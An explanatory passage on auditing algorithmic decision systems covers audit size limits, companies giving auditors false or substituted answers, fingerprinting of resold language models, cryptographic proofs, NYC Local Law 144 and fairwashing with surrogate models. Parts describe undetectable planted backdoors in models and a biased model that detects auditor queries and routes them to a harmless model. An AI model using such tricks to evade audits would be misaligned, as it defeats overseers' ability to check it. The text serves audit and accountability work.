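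*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method of choosing queries solves this problem when the family can produce any pattern of answers. If the auditor has queried a share s₁ of one group and s₂ of the other, the gaps that remain possible span a range of 2 − (s₁ + s₂). The gap can run from −1 to +1, so the range starts at 2, and querying 10 per cent of each group only narrows it to 1.8. The range depends on the share of each group queried, not on which people the auditor picks, so random sampling does as well as any other strategy. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible inputs, yes-or-no predictions, an auditor who knows everybody's group, and a company that never contradicts an answer it has given. A second result extends the conclusion to families that can fit any answers on the audited inputs while keeping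 their errors elsewhere within a bound.

The same researchers tested how flexible real models are by trying 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets, with a random audit of 10 per cent of each. On the two larger datasets, the company could change the gap only a little with linear models and perceptrons. With tree-based models, which were then the strongest type for tables of data, it could change the gap across nearly the full range of 2 on census records. The effect was much weaker on the COMPAS data, where none of the models fitted arbitrary answers well.

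Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how far a company could widen the gap between two groups after an audit of a given size. Suppose a bank's records cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and its model approves 600 of the men and 550 of the women, a gap of 5 percentage points. To widen the gap as far as possible, the bank would approve the 400 men it now refuses and refuse the 550 women it now approves, reversing N = 950 decisions. An auditor with a budget of B queries can protect at most B of those decisions, so the bank can still raise the gap by at least (N − B)/s, where s is the size of the larger group. With 200 queries, that is 75 percentage points, however well the auditor chooses them.

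That figure describes what the audit fails to rule out. No bank would make such a change, since it would mean rejecting hundreds of women it expects to repay and lending to men it expects to default. The bound also assumes a model that can learn any pattern. When Verma and colleagues tried the manipulation with actual linear and neural classifiers, the change was always smaller than the bound. An auditor who returned unannounced with fresh queries would also have a good chance of noticing a change close to that size, but a certificate from a single audit covers little more than the model as it stood that day.

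### Behaviour planted to escape detection

Enough queries will eventually reveal an accidental failure, but they may never reveal one that somebody has hidden deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan model. The model is as accurate as promised, but it also approves anyone whose application contains a slight, secret alteration. The firm can then sell that alteration to customers. They prove that a firm could hide such a backdoor so well that nobody without its secret key could feasibly find a single input on which the doctored model and the honest original differ, even by querying both.

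The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, because finding a triggering input without the key would amount to forging a signature. It also assumes that the tester has realistic computing power (formally, that it runs in polynomial time). The theorem concerns behaviour that whoever trains the model plants deliberately, so it is not evidence that such behaviour arises by accident, and it doesn't estimate how often anyone plants it.

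Inputs that trigger a planted behaviour almost never turn up among normal applications, so the auditor can estimate selection rates as well as before. But the auditor can't conclude from a fruitless search, however long, that the model has no planted behaviour. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries is different, because 30,000 random queries would probably reveal it.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss some partial remedies. The firm could prove that it followed an agreed training procedure, but this takes far more computing than the training. It also only works if the firm just supplies computing power, because a bank that is also paying for the firm's expertise in designing the model has no agreed procedure to check against. The bank could instead add random noise to every application before the model scores it, which can disable the trigger. But the bank would need to know roughly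 how large the secret alterations are, and a firm that knows what noise to expect can design the trigger to withstand it.

### Answers that don't come from the deployed model

An auditor's queries may not reach the company's real model. Regulators usually announce their audits, and even when they don't, a company can often recognise an auditor's queries and answer them differently from everyone else's. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum number of false answers needed to hide a gap between two groups. It is the part of the gap that the company needs to hide, multiplied by the number of people in the smaller group. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, two false answers can hide 1 percentage point and 20 can hide 10. If the auditor queries 380 men and only 20 women, two false answers can hide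 10 points, because each woman's answer changes the women's rate by 5 points.

Their main real example comes from advertising. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public Ad Library. It then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, without screening advertisers systematically. The regulators were not auditing a prediction model, but they faced the same problem, because they could easily mistake cleaned-up search results for a cleaner platform.

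Other discrepancies have less sinister explanations. Godinot and colleagues also mention that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation on the platform, and that errors in shared data undermined published research.

An auditor of a language model may be querying a different model from the one intended. Many customers reach a model through a reseller, which takes payment for an expensive model and can save money by secretly sending some or all requests to a cheaper one. An auditor who tests through such a service may attribute one company's failures to another, and an audit of the official service is weak evidence of what the reseller's customers get.

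The more material a company gives an auditor, the more it could tamper with. If it provides training inputs, it chooses which records to include, and leaving some out can change a group's selection rate without falsifying any prediction. If it also provides outcomes, it could alter those. An auditor can check a prediction by rerunning the model, but needs another source, perhaps a credit bureau, to check whether somebody repaid a loan. A simplified model that the company offers as an explanation can also mislead.

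Swapped answers are hard to catch from the outside, as Goyal and colleagues' experiments showed.

### Check queries and hidden choices

One remedy is to plant check queries whose right answers the auditor already knows. The auditor can learn the model's normal answers to them by posing as an ordinary customer, or have people label them independently. Suppose the audit has n queries, k of them are checks, and the company falsifies m of the answers. If q is the probability that the company can't tell a check query from the others, Godinot and colleagues put the chance of catching at least one false answer at 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

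With 20 checks among 400 queries, all of them well disguised (q = 1), the auditor has a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one false answer if the company gives 20, but only about a 10 per cent chance if it gives two. So check queries can expose a company with a lot to hide but work poorly against one that is just over the limit. They also depend on secrecy, because a company that knows exactly what the auditor knows can answer accordingly. Earlier research found that an auditor's prior knowledge can expose manipulation under certain conditions, as long as the company doesn't have that information.

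Godinot and colleagues propose hiding which queries count. The company must answer far more queries than the audit needs. The auditor then collects the answers it wants through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of looking up database entries without revealing which ones. An additional check stops the company from changing its answers in the meantime. Because the company can't tell which few hundred answers matter, it has to falsify many more, and the researchers prove that this makes detection more likely. The method needs no change to the model and adds little work for the auditor. But it doesn't by itself ensure that the answers come from the model customers use. A company could answer every query with a fairer model, and the auditor would need check queries or other outside knowledge to notice.

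### Fingerprints of language models

Auditors can sometimes recognise a substituted model by its behaviour. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, uses questions to which a model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one. GPT-5.4, for example, consistently gives the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane as 126 °C. Such questions lie between common facts, which most models get right, and very obscure ones, on which a model's own answers vary. In tests on four models, each repeated its own earlier answers to these questions 84 to 93 per cent of the time, while the other models matched them only 44 to 79 per cent of the time.

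The auditor first collects a few hundred of these questions through the official service and discards any with unstable answers. It then asks the official service the remaining questions again to measure how often the model's answers change, and calculates a cautious upper limit for that rate. Finally, it asks the reseller the same questions. If the reseller's answers differ from the stored ones more often than the upper limit can plausibly explain, the auditor flags the reseller.

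Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial models. The method caught all 155 substitutions of a model from the same or a lower price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of a model against itself. It also raised none in 28 further tests in September 2026, on a pool that included newer models. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, no false alarms in 44 tests puts the true rate below about 7 per cent, if the tests were independent. An auditor would want to be surer than that before accusing a business of fraud. The method is cheap to repeat, though. With the questions already prepared, the most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67.

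On six real reselling platforms, the method flagged 7 of 28 services. Six of the seven claimed to offer Claude models. Answers from the official Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from its stored answers 1.3 per cent of the time, while answers from two resellers' versions differed from those stored answers 13.4 and 43.8 per cent of the time. A third reseller's version differed 5.4 per cent of the time and passed. Fang and colleagues treat a flag as grounds for further investigation, because it shows that a service's answers differ from the official ones but not why.

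The fingerprinting method misses some alterations. It is designed to tolerate compressed (quantised) versions of the same model, and it flagged none of the nine tested. A reseller that sends only some requests to a different model is harder to catch. In simulations with two rounds of questions, detection reached 95 per cent only once the reseller was diverting 15 to 34 per cent of requests to a budget model, or 22 to 55 per cent to a model of similar class. Fingerprints can also become outdated when the official model changes. After about six months, 10 of 11 retested models still matched their original fingerprints, but GLM-5 disagreed with its stored answers 16.5 per cent of the time, up from 4.2 per cent.

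The method offers no cryptographic security, because a reseller that could recognise the test questions perfectly could send only those to the genuine model. It also needs an official service to compare with, so it is useful against a dishonest reseller but can't show whether the developer itself treats auditors and customers alike. It can't be used on a bank's private credit model, which has no official version for comparison.

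### Proofs, and what they leave out

Cryptography offers firmer guarantees about a narrower question, whether a company carried out a computation correctly. A zero-knowledge proof can convince an auditor that it did without revealing the model or the data. Researchers have built such proofs to show that a company trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint, or that a model met a fairness standard on the data it received in use. These proofs need the company's cooperation and can take a lot of computing. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

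A valid proof that a computation was done correctly can still support a false conclusion, because it doesn't check the inputs. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) makes this point about audits that pool the results of several auditors. A proof that somebody added up the results correctly doesn't show that each auditor reported the model's real answers, and one of them may be colluding with the company. The paper's remedy is to compare each auditor's new report with its earlier ones.

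*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) addresses a different problem, the amount of work needed to check a company's claim. It uses interactive proofs in which the company does most of the work and the auditor verifies a small part of it. Suppose a company claims that 4 per cent of its chatbot's answers are harmful. The auditor wants to accept the claim if it is within 1 percentage point of the truth and reject it if it is more than 2 points out. The tolerance gap, g, is the difference between these thresholds, 1 point or 0.01.

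In the simplest version, the auditor sends the company a random sample of prompts. The company runs them all, has the answers graded, and returns the grades. The auditor checks that the average fits the claim, then grades a few randomly chosen answers itself. To get a claim accepted that should fail, the company has to falsify roughly a fraction g of the grades. If 1 per cent are false, 300 random checks will catch at least one 95 per cent of the time. In general, the company does on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor on the order of 1/g. When g is 1 per cent, these are 10,000 and 100, each multiplied by a constant that depends on how much certainty the auditor wants. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither number can be substantially reduced. The saving is largest when evaluation is expensive, as it is when people have to judge each answer.

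The same method covers accuracy, calibration and the usual measures of fairness. For example, a gap in selection rates between two groups can be broken down into four claims of this kind, two for each group: the group's share of the population, and the share of the population that is both in the group and approved.

However, if the inputs have to come from a real population, the auditor still needs on the order of 1/g² fresh ones, and interacting with the company doesn't reduce that number unless the rate in question is close to 0 or 100 per cent. Inputs from a public generator are much easier to get. The parties can use a lottery draw to choose the test set after the company has fixed its model. The company then runs the set once, and any number of auditors can check the results.

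But the certificate then applies to generated people. Suppose the generated and real populations differ by 1 per cent in total variation distance, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than 1 percentage point between them. An overall rate can then be wrong by at most 1 point. The guarantee is much weaker for small groups, which are often the ones a fairness audit is meant to protect. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the generated population, its selection rate could be wrong by as much as 50 points.

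The method also works only if honest disagreement between the company's graders and the auditor's averages less than half of g. With g at 1 point, that means less than 0.5 per cent, which seems optimistic for judgements about what counts as harmful.

Finally, Couteau and colleagues assume that the company freezes its model before the audit, and any later update needs a new certificate. The auditor's own checks must also run on the model that customers use. If the company sends both its 10,000 evaluations and the auditor's 300 checks to a better-behaved model, the grades will match and the proof will be accepted.

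## Running the model on its training inputs

An auditor with the training inputs can run every record through the model instead of inventing test cases. The records contain real combinations of facts in realistic proportions, so the auditor can count how often changing one fact changes the decision. If a bank's model takes 0.09 off every woman's score, the auditor can change the sex on each application and see whether the decision reverses for 2 per cent of applicants or 30 per cent.

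Comparing groups is even simpler because it needs only the original records. Suppose a lender's file holds 600 applications from group A and 400 from group B, and the lender's model approves 360 from A and 160 from B. The selection rates are 60 and 40 per cent, so the demographic parity gap (the difference between the rates) is 20 percentage points, and the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) is 40/60, or 0.67.

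US agencies use a guideline called the four-fifths rule to assess such ratios in hiring, and auditors often apply it to other decisions. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the threshold is 48 per cent, so the model would have to approve 32 more people from group B to reach it. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

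The ratio and the gap can lead to different conclusions. Approval rates of 3 and 2 per cent also give a ratio of 0.67, but the gap is only 1 point. Rates of 98 and 90 per cent pass, with a ratio of 0.92, although the model refuses the second group five times as often. The precision of the ratio depends on the number of records. If the lender's 1,000 applications are a random sample of those it will receive, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.58 to 0.76, all of it below 0.8. With 100 applications and the same rates, it would run from about 0.43 to 1.03, and the auditor couldn't rule out equal rates.

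Without outcomes, the auditor can't tell whether the impact ratio of 0.67 reflects a real difference in risk or a model that rejects good borrowers. Equal approval rates don't settle the question either. A lender could approve the most reliable 60 per cent of group A and a random 60 per cent of group B. The ratio would be 1.00, but the lender would refuse many good borrowers from group B and lend to many bad ones.

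### Past inputs and present applicants

The people in the training file may differ from those who apply now. A lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to, so its file may contain no refused applicants, and approval rates calculated from it will probably be too high. Developers also reweight records or add extra ones from minority groups, which Koshiyama and colleagues list as ways to reduce bias, so the file may not match the developer's own past customers either.

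A change in the mix of applicants can change the impact ratio even if the model stays the same. Suppose group B's 400 applicants include 200 employees, of whom the model approves 60 per cent, and 200 self-employed people, of whom it approves 20 per cent. That gives the 160 approvals above. If the next 400 applicants from group B include 300 self-employed people, the model approves only 120, and the impact ratio falls to 0.50 if nothing changes for group A. An auditor should run the model on recent applications if they are available. If only the new mix is known, the auditor can reweight the old records, as long as today's self-employed applicants resemble the earlier ones.

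A model may also have partly memorised its training records, which membership inference exploits. Its predictions for those people then lean towards what happened to them, and the selection rates may not hold for new people. The auditor can check for this by comparing the model's results on the training records with its results on the validation records, which the developer doesn't use to fit the model's parameters.

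Real records are a good starting point for synthetic ones. Koshiyama and colleagues suggest generating inputs close to the training distribution and shifting them gradually to see how brittle the model is. The lender's auditor might cut every income by 5 per cent, as a mild recession could, and run the records through the model again. Suppose approvals fall from 360 to 342 in group A and from 160 to 128 in group B. The impact ratio then drops from 0.67 to 0.56, because a larger share of group B was only just above the cut-off. The auditor could have found the cut-off with invented inputs, but needs the real records to count how many applicants are close to it.

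### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate selection rates for certain automated hiring and promotion tools. Employers may not use these tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Koshiyama and colleagues classify the law under outcome access, although it doesn't require data on actual outcomes. They classify disparate impact, which involves the same kind of comparison, under input access. They seem to be using "outcomes" to mean decisions.

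The law might not require query access. The city's detailed rule, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), lets an auditor base the selection rate on everyone who moves forward in the hiring process. One example in the rule counts Hispanic women "selected for an interview after use of" a tool, so the rate can reflect a recruiter's judgement as well as the model's prediction. An auditor can calculate it from the employer's records without running the model.

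For tools that give scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. The resulting impact ratio may not reflect how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

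The rule requires separate figures for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal disparities that the other figures miss. In the city's worked example of 2,571 applicants, no sex or racial category has an impact ratio below 0.84, but Native American women have one of 0.789. The tool selected seven of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rule also lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if they justify the omission and report the group's size and selection rate. An auditor could therefore omit the only ratio below four-fifths in the city's example.

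Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find between July 2023, when enforcement began, and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Just over half included an impact ratio below 0.8, which does not break the law because it sets no minimum ratio. Fifty-four per cent included a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the rule's definition. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

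The rule allows auditors to calculate the ratios from records pooled across several employers, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Sixteen per cent of reports used test data instead of records from real use. One audit had produced its applicants' scores with a random number generator, so it could not show how the tool treats applicants.

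The small number of published audits doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law. Employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a problem that *Null Compliance* (2024) calls "null compliance."

The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. It adds that the department received only two complaints in two years and accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In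 November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale told its clients to expect more aggressive enforcement, in *Don’t Try This in New York City*.

### Missing group labels

To calculate any of these rates, the auditor has to know which group each person belongs to. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 83 per cent of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for more than half.

The researchers calculated how much this could matter. If s of a group's n known members are selected and x further applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). They then divided both limits by the highest group's reported rate to get limits on the impact ratio. If the lender also has 100 applicants with no recorded group, Group B's true rate could be anywhere from 32 to 52 per cent, and its impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 0.87.

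On this basis, 70 per cent of the published impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because it assigns every unlabelled applicant to whichever group is being examined. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that unlabelled applicants had the same demographic mix as the labelled ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Auditors with individual records can narrow the range, because they know what the model predicted for each unlabelled person. If the lender's model approved 50 of the 100, the ratio must lie between 0.56 and 0.84. The published summaries don't give enough detail to do this.

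Some organisations have no demographic labels. US consumer lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants about race, except for mortgages. Auditors then often guess race from surnames and addresses, but Zaccour and colleagues cite research by Kallus and others showing that such guesses are unreliable for measuring disparities.

The lending example shows how badly guesses about group membership can mislead. Suppose the auditor guesses wrong for a quarter of each group, and the mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions. Each guessed group is then a mix of the two real ones. The measured selection rates are 56 and 47 per cent, and the impact ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule.

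But suppose the auditor guesses applicants' groups from their postcodes and the model also relies on postcodes. If the model approves 70 per cent of applicants in the areas the auditor labels A and 30 per cent in those labelled B, the measured ratio is 0.43. In both cases the model approves 360 people from the real group A and 160 from the real group B, so the true ratio is still 0.67. To correct the result, the auditor therefore has to know both how often the guesses are wrong and whether the errors correlate with the model's decisions.

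### Reduced, noisy and synthetic records

Companies often want to protect the privacy of the people in their data before sharing it. Zaccour and colleagues tested how this affects an audit, using the Georgia parole records and a dataset on public health insurance among 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They trained a model on 70 per cent of each dataset and audited it on the rest, repeating this over 100 random splits. Then they degraded the audit data and checked how often the new estimates fell inside the original 95 per cent interval.

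One column of the table gives results for the parole data with the model's actual gap of 7 percentage points between Black and white people. The other gives results for a much larger gap, which the researchers created by assigning 95 per cent of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

| What the auditor receives | Estimates inside the interval, actual gap | Estimates inside the interval, large gap |
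|---|---|---|
| Group totals for 7,750 people, with moderate noise | 100% | 100% |
| 30 per cent of the individual records | 72% | 65% |
| Records without the six weakest predictors | 92% | under 1% |
| Records with 5 per cent of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 73% | under 1% |
| Synthetic records from three generators | 3–7% | under 1% |

Noisy totals did well because the noise was small compared with the counts. The noise was added through differential privacy, a technique that makes published figures depend very little on any one person. At the setting in the table, each count changes by about two people on average. In the lending example, 360 approvals might become 358, which hardly affects the rate. In New York's example, where seven of 17 women were selected, a change of two would affect the rate a great deal.

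The worst results came from synthetic records, which describe artificial people and are generated by programs that have learned the statistical patterns of real records. Whenever the real data contained a gap between groups, the synthetic data understated it. One generator, PrivBayes, showed no gap regardless of the size of the real one, while the others at least distinguished small gaps from large ones. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness audits, and they warn that a company could hide a disparity by supplying synthetic data while claiming to be transparent. Auditors can still shift real records to test robustness, because they have the originals to compare with.

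Some results for the large gap may be too pessimistic. The researchers assigned people to groups according to the model's predictions, so anything that changes a prediction also weakens the artificial link between prediction and group. A missing predictor might obscure real discrimination less. An estimate can also fall outside the interval and still lead an auditor to the right conclusion. Even so, a company that removes a few columns to protect privacy could make its model look fairer, and an auditor who doesn't know the full list of predictors wouldn't notice.

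### Searching many subgroups

A model can treat two broad groups equally and still disadvantage people who belong to both. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each combination of sex and group. It approves 80 of the women and 20 of the men in group A, and 20 of the women and 80 of the men in group B. The selection rate is 50 per cent for each sex and each group, but the impact ratio between the worst and best combinations is 0.25. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) call this "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*.

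There are too many combinations of attributes to check them all. Ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which the auditor may specify or ignore, give 59,048 possible groups. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group can be as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution in general. In practice, an auditor can search by training an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the algorithm finds a rule that predicts refusals well, the people who fit the rule are a group worth checking.

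They also multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population. A 40-point disparity for 1 per cent of applicants then counts the same as a 4-point disparity for 10 per cent. The weighting stops tiny groups with extreme rates from dominating the search, but it gives little weight to serious harm done to a small minority.

A wide search will also produce false alarms. If a model treated everyone alike, testing 59,048 groups one by one at the usual 5 per cent level would still flag about 2,950 of them by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) describes a way to assess many groups at once. The auditor repeatedly resamples the audit records to see how much the groups' estimates vary by chance, then sets error margins wide enough to cover all the groups together. The auditor can then flag groups with a disparity, or certify that a group's disparity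 is below a limit, with a known risk of error across the whole search.

No method can make up for having too few people in a group. Zaccour and colleagues estimate that even with complete data, an auditor needs at least several hundred records for each group. If each attribute splits the lender's 1,000 applicants in half, a group defined by three attributes contains 125 people.

### Crafted and real data in court

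US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and the distinction affects which data an auditor needs. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group without adequate justification. Invented pairs isolate the protected attribute, so they are natural evidence of disparate treatment, but they are weak evidence of disparate impact because it depends on what happens to a real population.

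Courts don't reject a claim just because it rests on an invented situation. In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed a Black woman to sue over false information about vacant flats, although she had only posed as a prospective tenant to test the company. But that company had dealt with a real person. A company could more easily object that an auditor's invented applicant never existed and never would, especially if a search tool chose an unusual combination of facts to produce a difference in results.

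Companies can also challenge audits that use real records. When ProPublica's journalists reported racial disparities in the COMPAS reoffending scores, the company behind the scores and some academics disputed the analysis. Zaccour and colleagues blame such disputes largely on poor access, and note that ProPublica's data may have lacked some of the model's inputs. Data on actual applicants can also understate a disparity if a requirement discourages people from applying. In Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977), the Supreme Court instead accepted national figures showing that Alabama's height and weight limits for prison guards would exclude over 40 per cent of women but under 1 per cent of men.

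An auditor with access to the training inputs can measure the model's selection rate for each group, and can also change one attribute on the same real applications to see how often the decision changes. Together, these results seem harder to dismiss than either test alone, because the applications are real except for the changed attribute.

Statistics on selection rates may now carry less weight with federal agencies. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC is moving to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with a final decision projected for November 2026. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that a Justice Department opinion holds selection procedures to be "presumptively job-related", a position that former EEOC leaders dispute. If courts accept that presumption, an employer with an impact ratio of 0.67 in hiring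 would be under less pressure to justify its selection procedure. New York employers would still have to publish their impact ratios, because Local Law 144 has its own definition of the ratio.

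## Feature influence and surrogate models

Selection rates can show that a lender's model approves fewer people from one group, but not which facts about the applicants produce the gap. To find out, an auditor can measure how much the predictions change when one input changes, or fit a simpler model to the predictions and study the simpler model instead.

Suppose a model takes only two inputs, whether applicants own their home and whether they have a mortgage. The lender's file holds four people.

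| Applicant | Owns home | Has mortgage | Prediction f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 0.60 |
| B | No | No | 0.60 |
| C | Yes | No | 0.90 |
| D | Yes | Yes | 0.80 |

Nobody in the data has a mortgage without owning a home, but an auditor can still make up such a person and query the model, which outputs 0.20.

**Partial dependence** is the average prediction after the auditor gives everyone the same value v for one input, j, and leaves their other inputs alone:

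PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with input j set to v)

If nobody has a mortgage, the four people score 0.60, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.90, an average of 0.75. If everyone has one, they score 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.80, an average of 0.50. A mortgage therefore seems to lower the average score by 0.25.

**Permutation influence** measures how much the predictions change when the auditor shuffles one column of the file. If xᵢ′ is record i with its shuffled value, the influence of that column is:

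Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′))²

The figure for the mortgage column, averaged over every possible shuffle, is 0.0225, and its square root is 0.15. The better-known version, permutation importance, measures how much shuffling increases the model's errors, so it needs outcomes. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that the increase in squared error is the sum of the squared change in predictions and a term that depends on the actual outcomes. An auditor without outcomes can calculate only the change in predictions.

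**Shapley values** divide one person's prediction among the inputs. They come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the inputs in a set S keep this person's values and the rest come from each record in the file in turn. With p inputs, the Shapley value of input j is:

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

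The sum covers every set S that leaves out j. In effect, the formula adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that j makes. For applicant D, the average prediction is 0.725 with nothing fixed, 0.875 with only the home fixed, 0.50 with only the mortgage fixed, and 0.80 with both fixed. Adding the mortgage changes the average prediction by −0.225 if it comes first and by −0.075 if it comes after the home, so its Shapley value is their mean, −0.15. The home's value is +0.225. The two values sum to +0.075, the difference between D's prediction of 0.80 and the starting average of 0.725.

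### Combinations that never occur

Only homeowners have mortgages, and for them a mortgage lowers the score by 10 points, from 0.90 to 0.80. The rest of the apparent 25-point effect comes from the invented renters with mortgages. The training data included no such people, so the model's score of 0.20 for them is a by-product of how the training method extends patterns beyond the data. If the developer changed that 0.20 to 0.60, no applicant in the file would get a different score, but D's Shapley value for the mortgage would go from −0.15 to −0.05.

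An auditor who has to invent applicants can easily avoid giving a renter a mortgage, but with dozens of inputs can't list every combination that never occurs. The training inputs show which combinations occur. In this example, the auditor could shuffle mortgages among homeowners only, which cuts the permutation influence from 0.0225 to 0.0025. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, regard methods that shuffle without such limits as flawed and propose conditional ones instead. Conditional methods also require the auditor to model how the inputs depend on each other.

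Limiting the combinations also changes what the Shapley values mean. If the auditor averages only over people who share the fixed facts, the value for D's mortgage changes from −0.15 to +0.0125, because having a mortgage implies owning a home and so gets some of the credit for it. The first value describes how the model uses the mortgage field, including for combinations of facts that no real person has, while the second partly reflects what the field reveals about the rest of the application. An auditor should probably report which version they used, since the sign can depend on it.

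Sometimes the auditor wants to include these links between inputs, for example when a model has no field for sex but may use a proxy. The presentation *Auditing Black Box Models* separates direct influence from indirect influence, which acts through other fields such as a postcode. The auditor can test a field's direct influence by replacing it with random noise. To measure indirect influence, the auditor alters the other fields until they no longer reveal the protected attribute, then checks how much accuracy the model loses. For example, the auditor could give the median woman and the median man the same income, and do the same at every other rank. An auditor without outcomes could measure the change in predictions instead of accuracy. Either way, the auditor needs realistic records and has to know each person's sex.

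Companies can also game such explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a biased model can escape notice if a detector spots the auditor's unusual inputs and sends them to a harmless model.

### Fitting a simpler model

A surrogate is a simpler model, g, that an auditor fits to the predictions of f in order to describe it. The auditor runs f on a set of inputs, chooses a family of readable models, such as short decision trees or linear formulas, and looks for the member that minimises:

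Σᵢ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² + λK

K is the number of terms or rules in the surrogate, and λ sets the penalty for having more of them. A global surrogate describes f as a whole and usually gives every input the same weight, wᵢ. A local surrogate describes f near one applicant, so inputs similar to that applicant's get more weight. The popular tool LIME builds local surrogates by making small changes to the applicant's record and querying the model on the changed versions.

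Fidelity is how closely g reproduces f, ideally on inputs that the auditor didn't use to fit it. For yes-or-no predictions, it is the share on which the two agree:

fidelity(g) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

When the model outputs scores, auditors often measure how well the surrogate matches it with R², which is 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)², where f is the model's score, g is the surrogate's, and f̄ is the average of f. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always guessing the average.

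An auditor can build a surrogate from queries alone. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020), in *Risk mitigation in algorithmic accountability*, recommend such "copies" when neither the training data nor the model's internals are accessible, and test the idea on a model of mortgage defaults. However, this can take many queries. When Hartmann and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate a hate-speech classifier, the imitation reproduced the gap between groups only after about 500 to 750 queries.

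High fidelity is evidence that a surrogate matches the model's predictions on inputs like those tested. It is not evidence that the surrogate shows how the model computes those predictions, or that the patterns in the surrogate are true of the world, though people often confuse these three claims. For the four applicants, the formula 0.60 + 0.30 × home − 0.10 × mortgage reproduces every prediction exactly, so its R² is 1. But for the renter with a mortgage, who is not one of the four, the formula gives 0.50 and the model gives 0.20.

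A surrogate can match a model's decisions without using the same method. For example, a surrogate that approves anyone with over three years in the same job might agree with a lender's model 95 per cent of the time even if the model looks only at income, because people who stay in a job tend to earn more. An auditor can test whether the model uses income or time in the job by querying it with applicants who have high incomes and new jobs. Queries can't show whether people with steady jobs repay more often, because that depends on the borrowers rather than the model.

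### Fairwashing

A company that chooses its own surrogate can make its model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. The company produces a surrogate that makes the same decisions, except that it approves 25 women the model refuses and refuses 25 men the model approves. The surrogate agrees with the model on 950 of the 1,000 people, a fidelity of 0.95, but shows no gap because it approves 275 men and 275 women.

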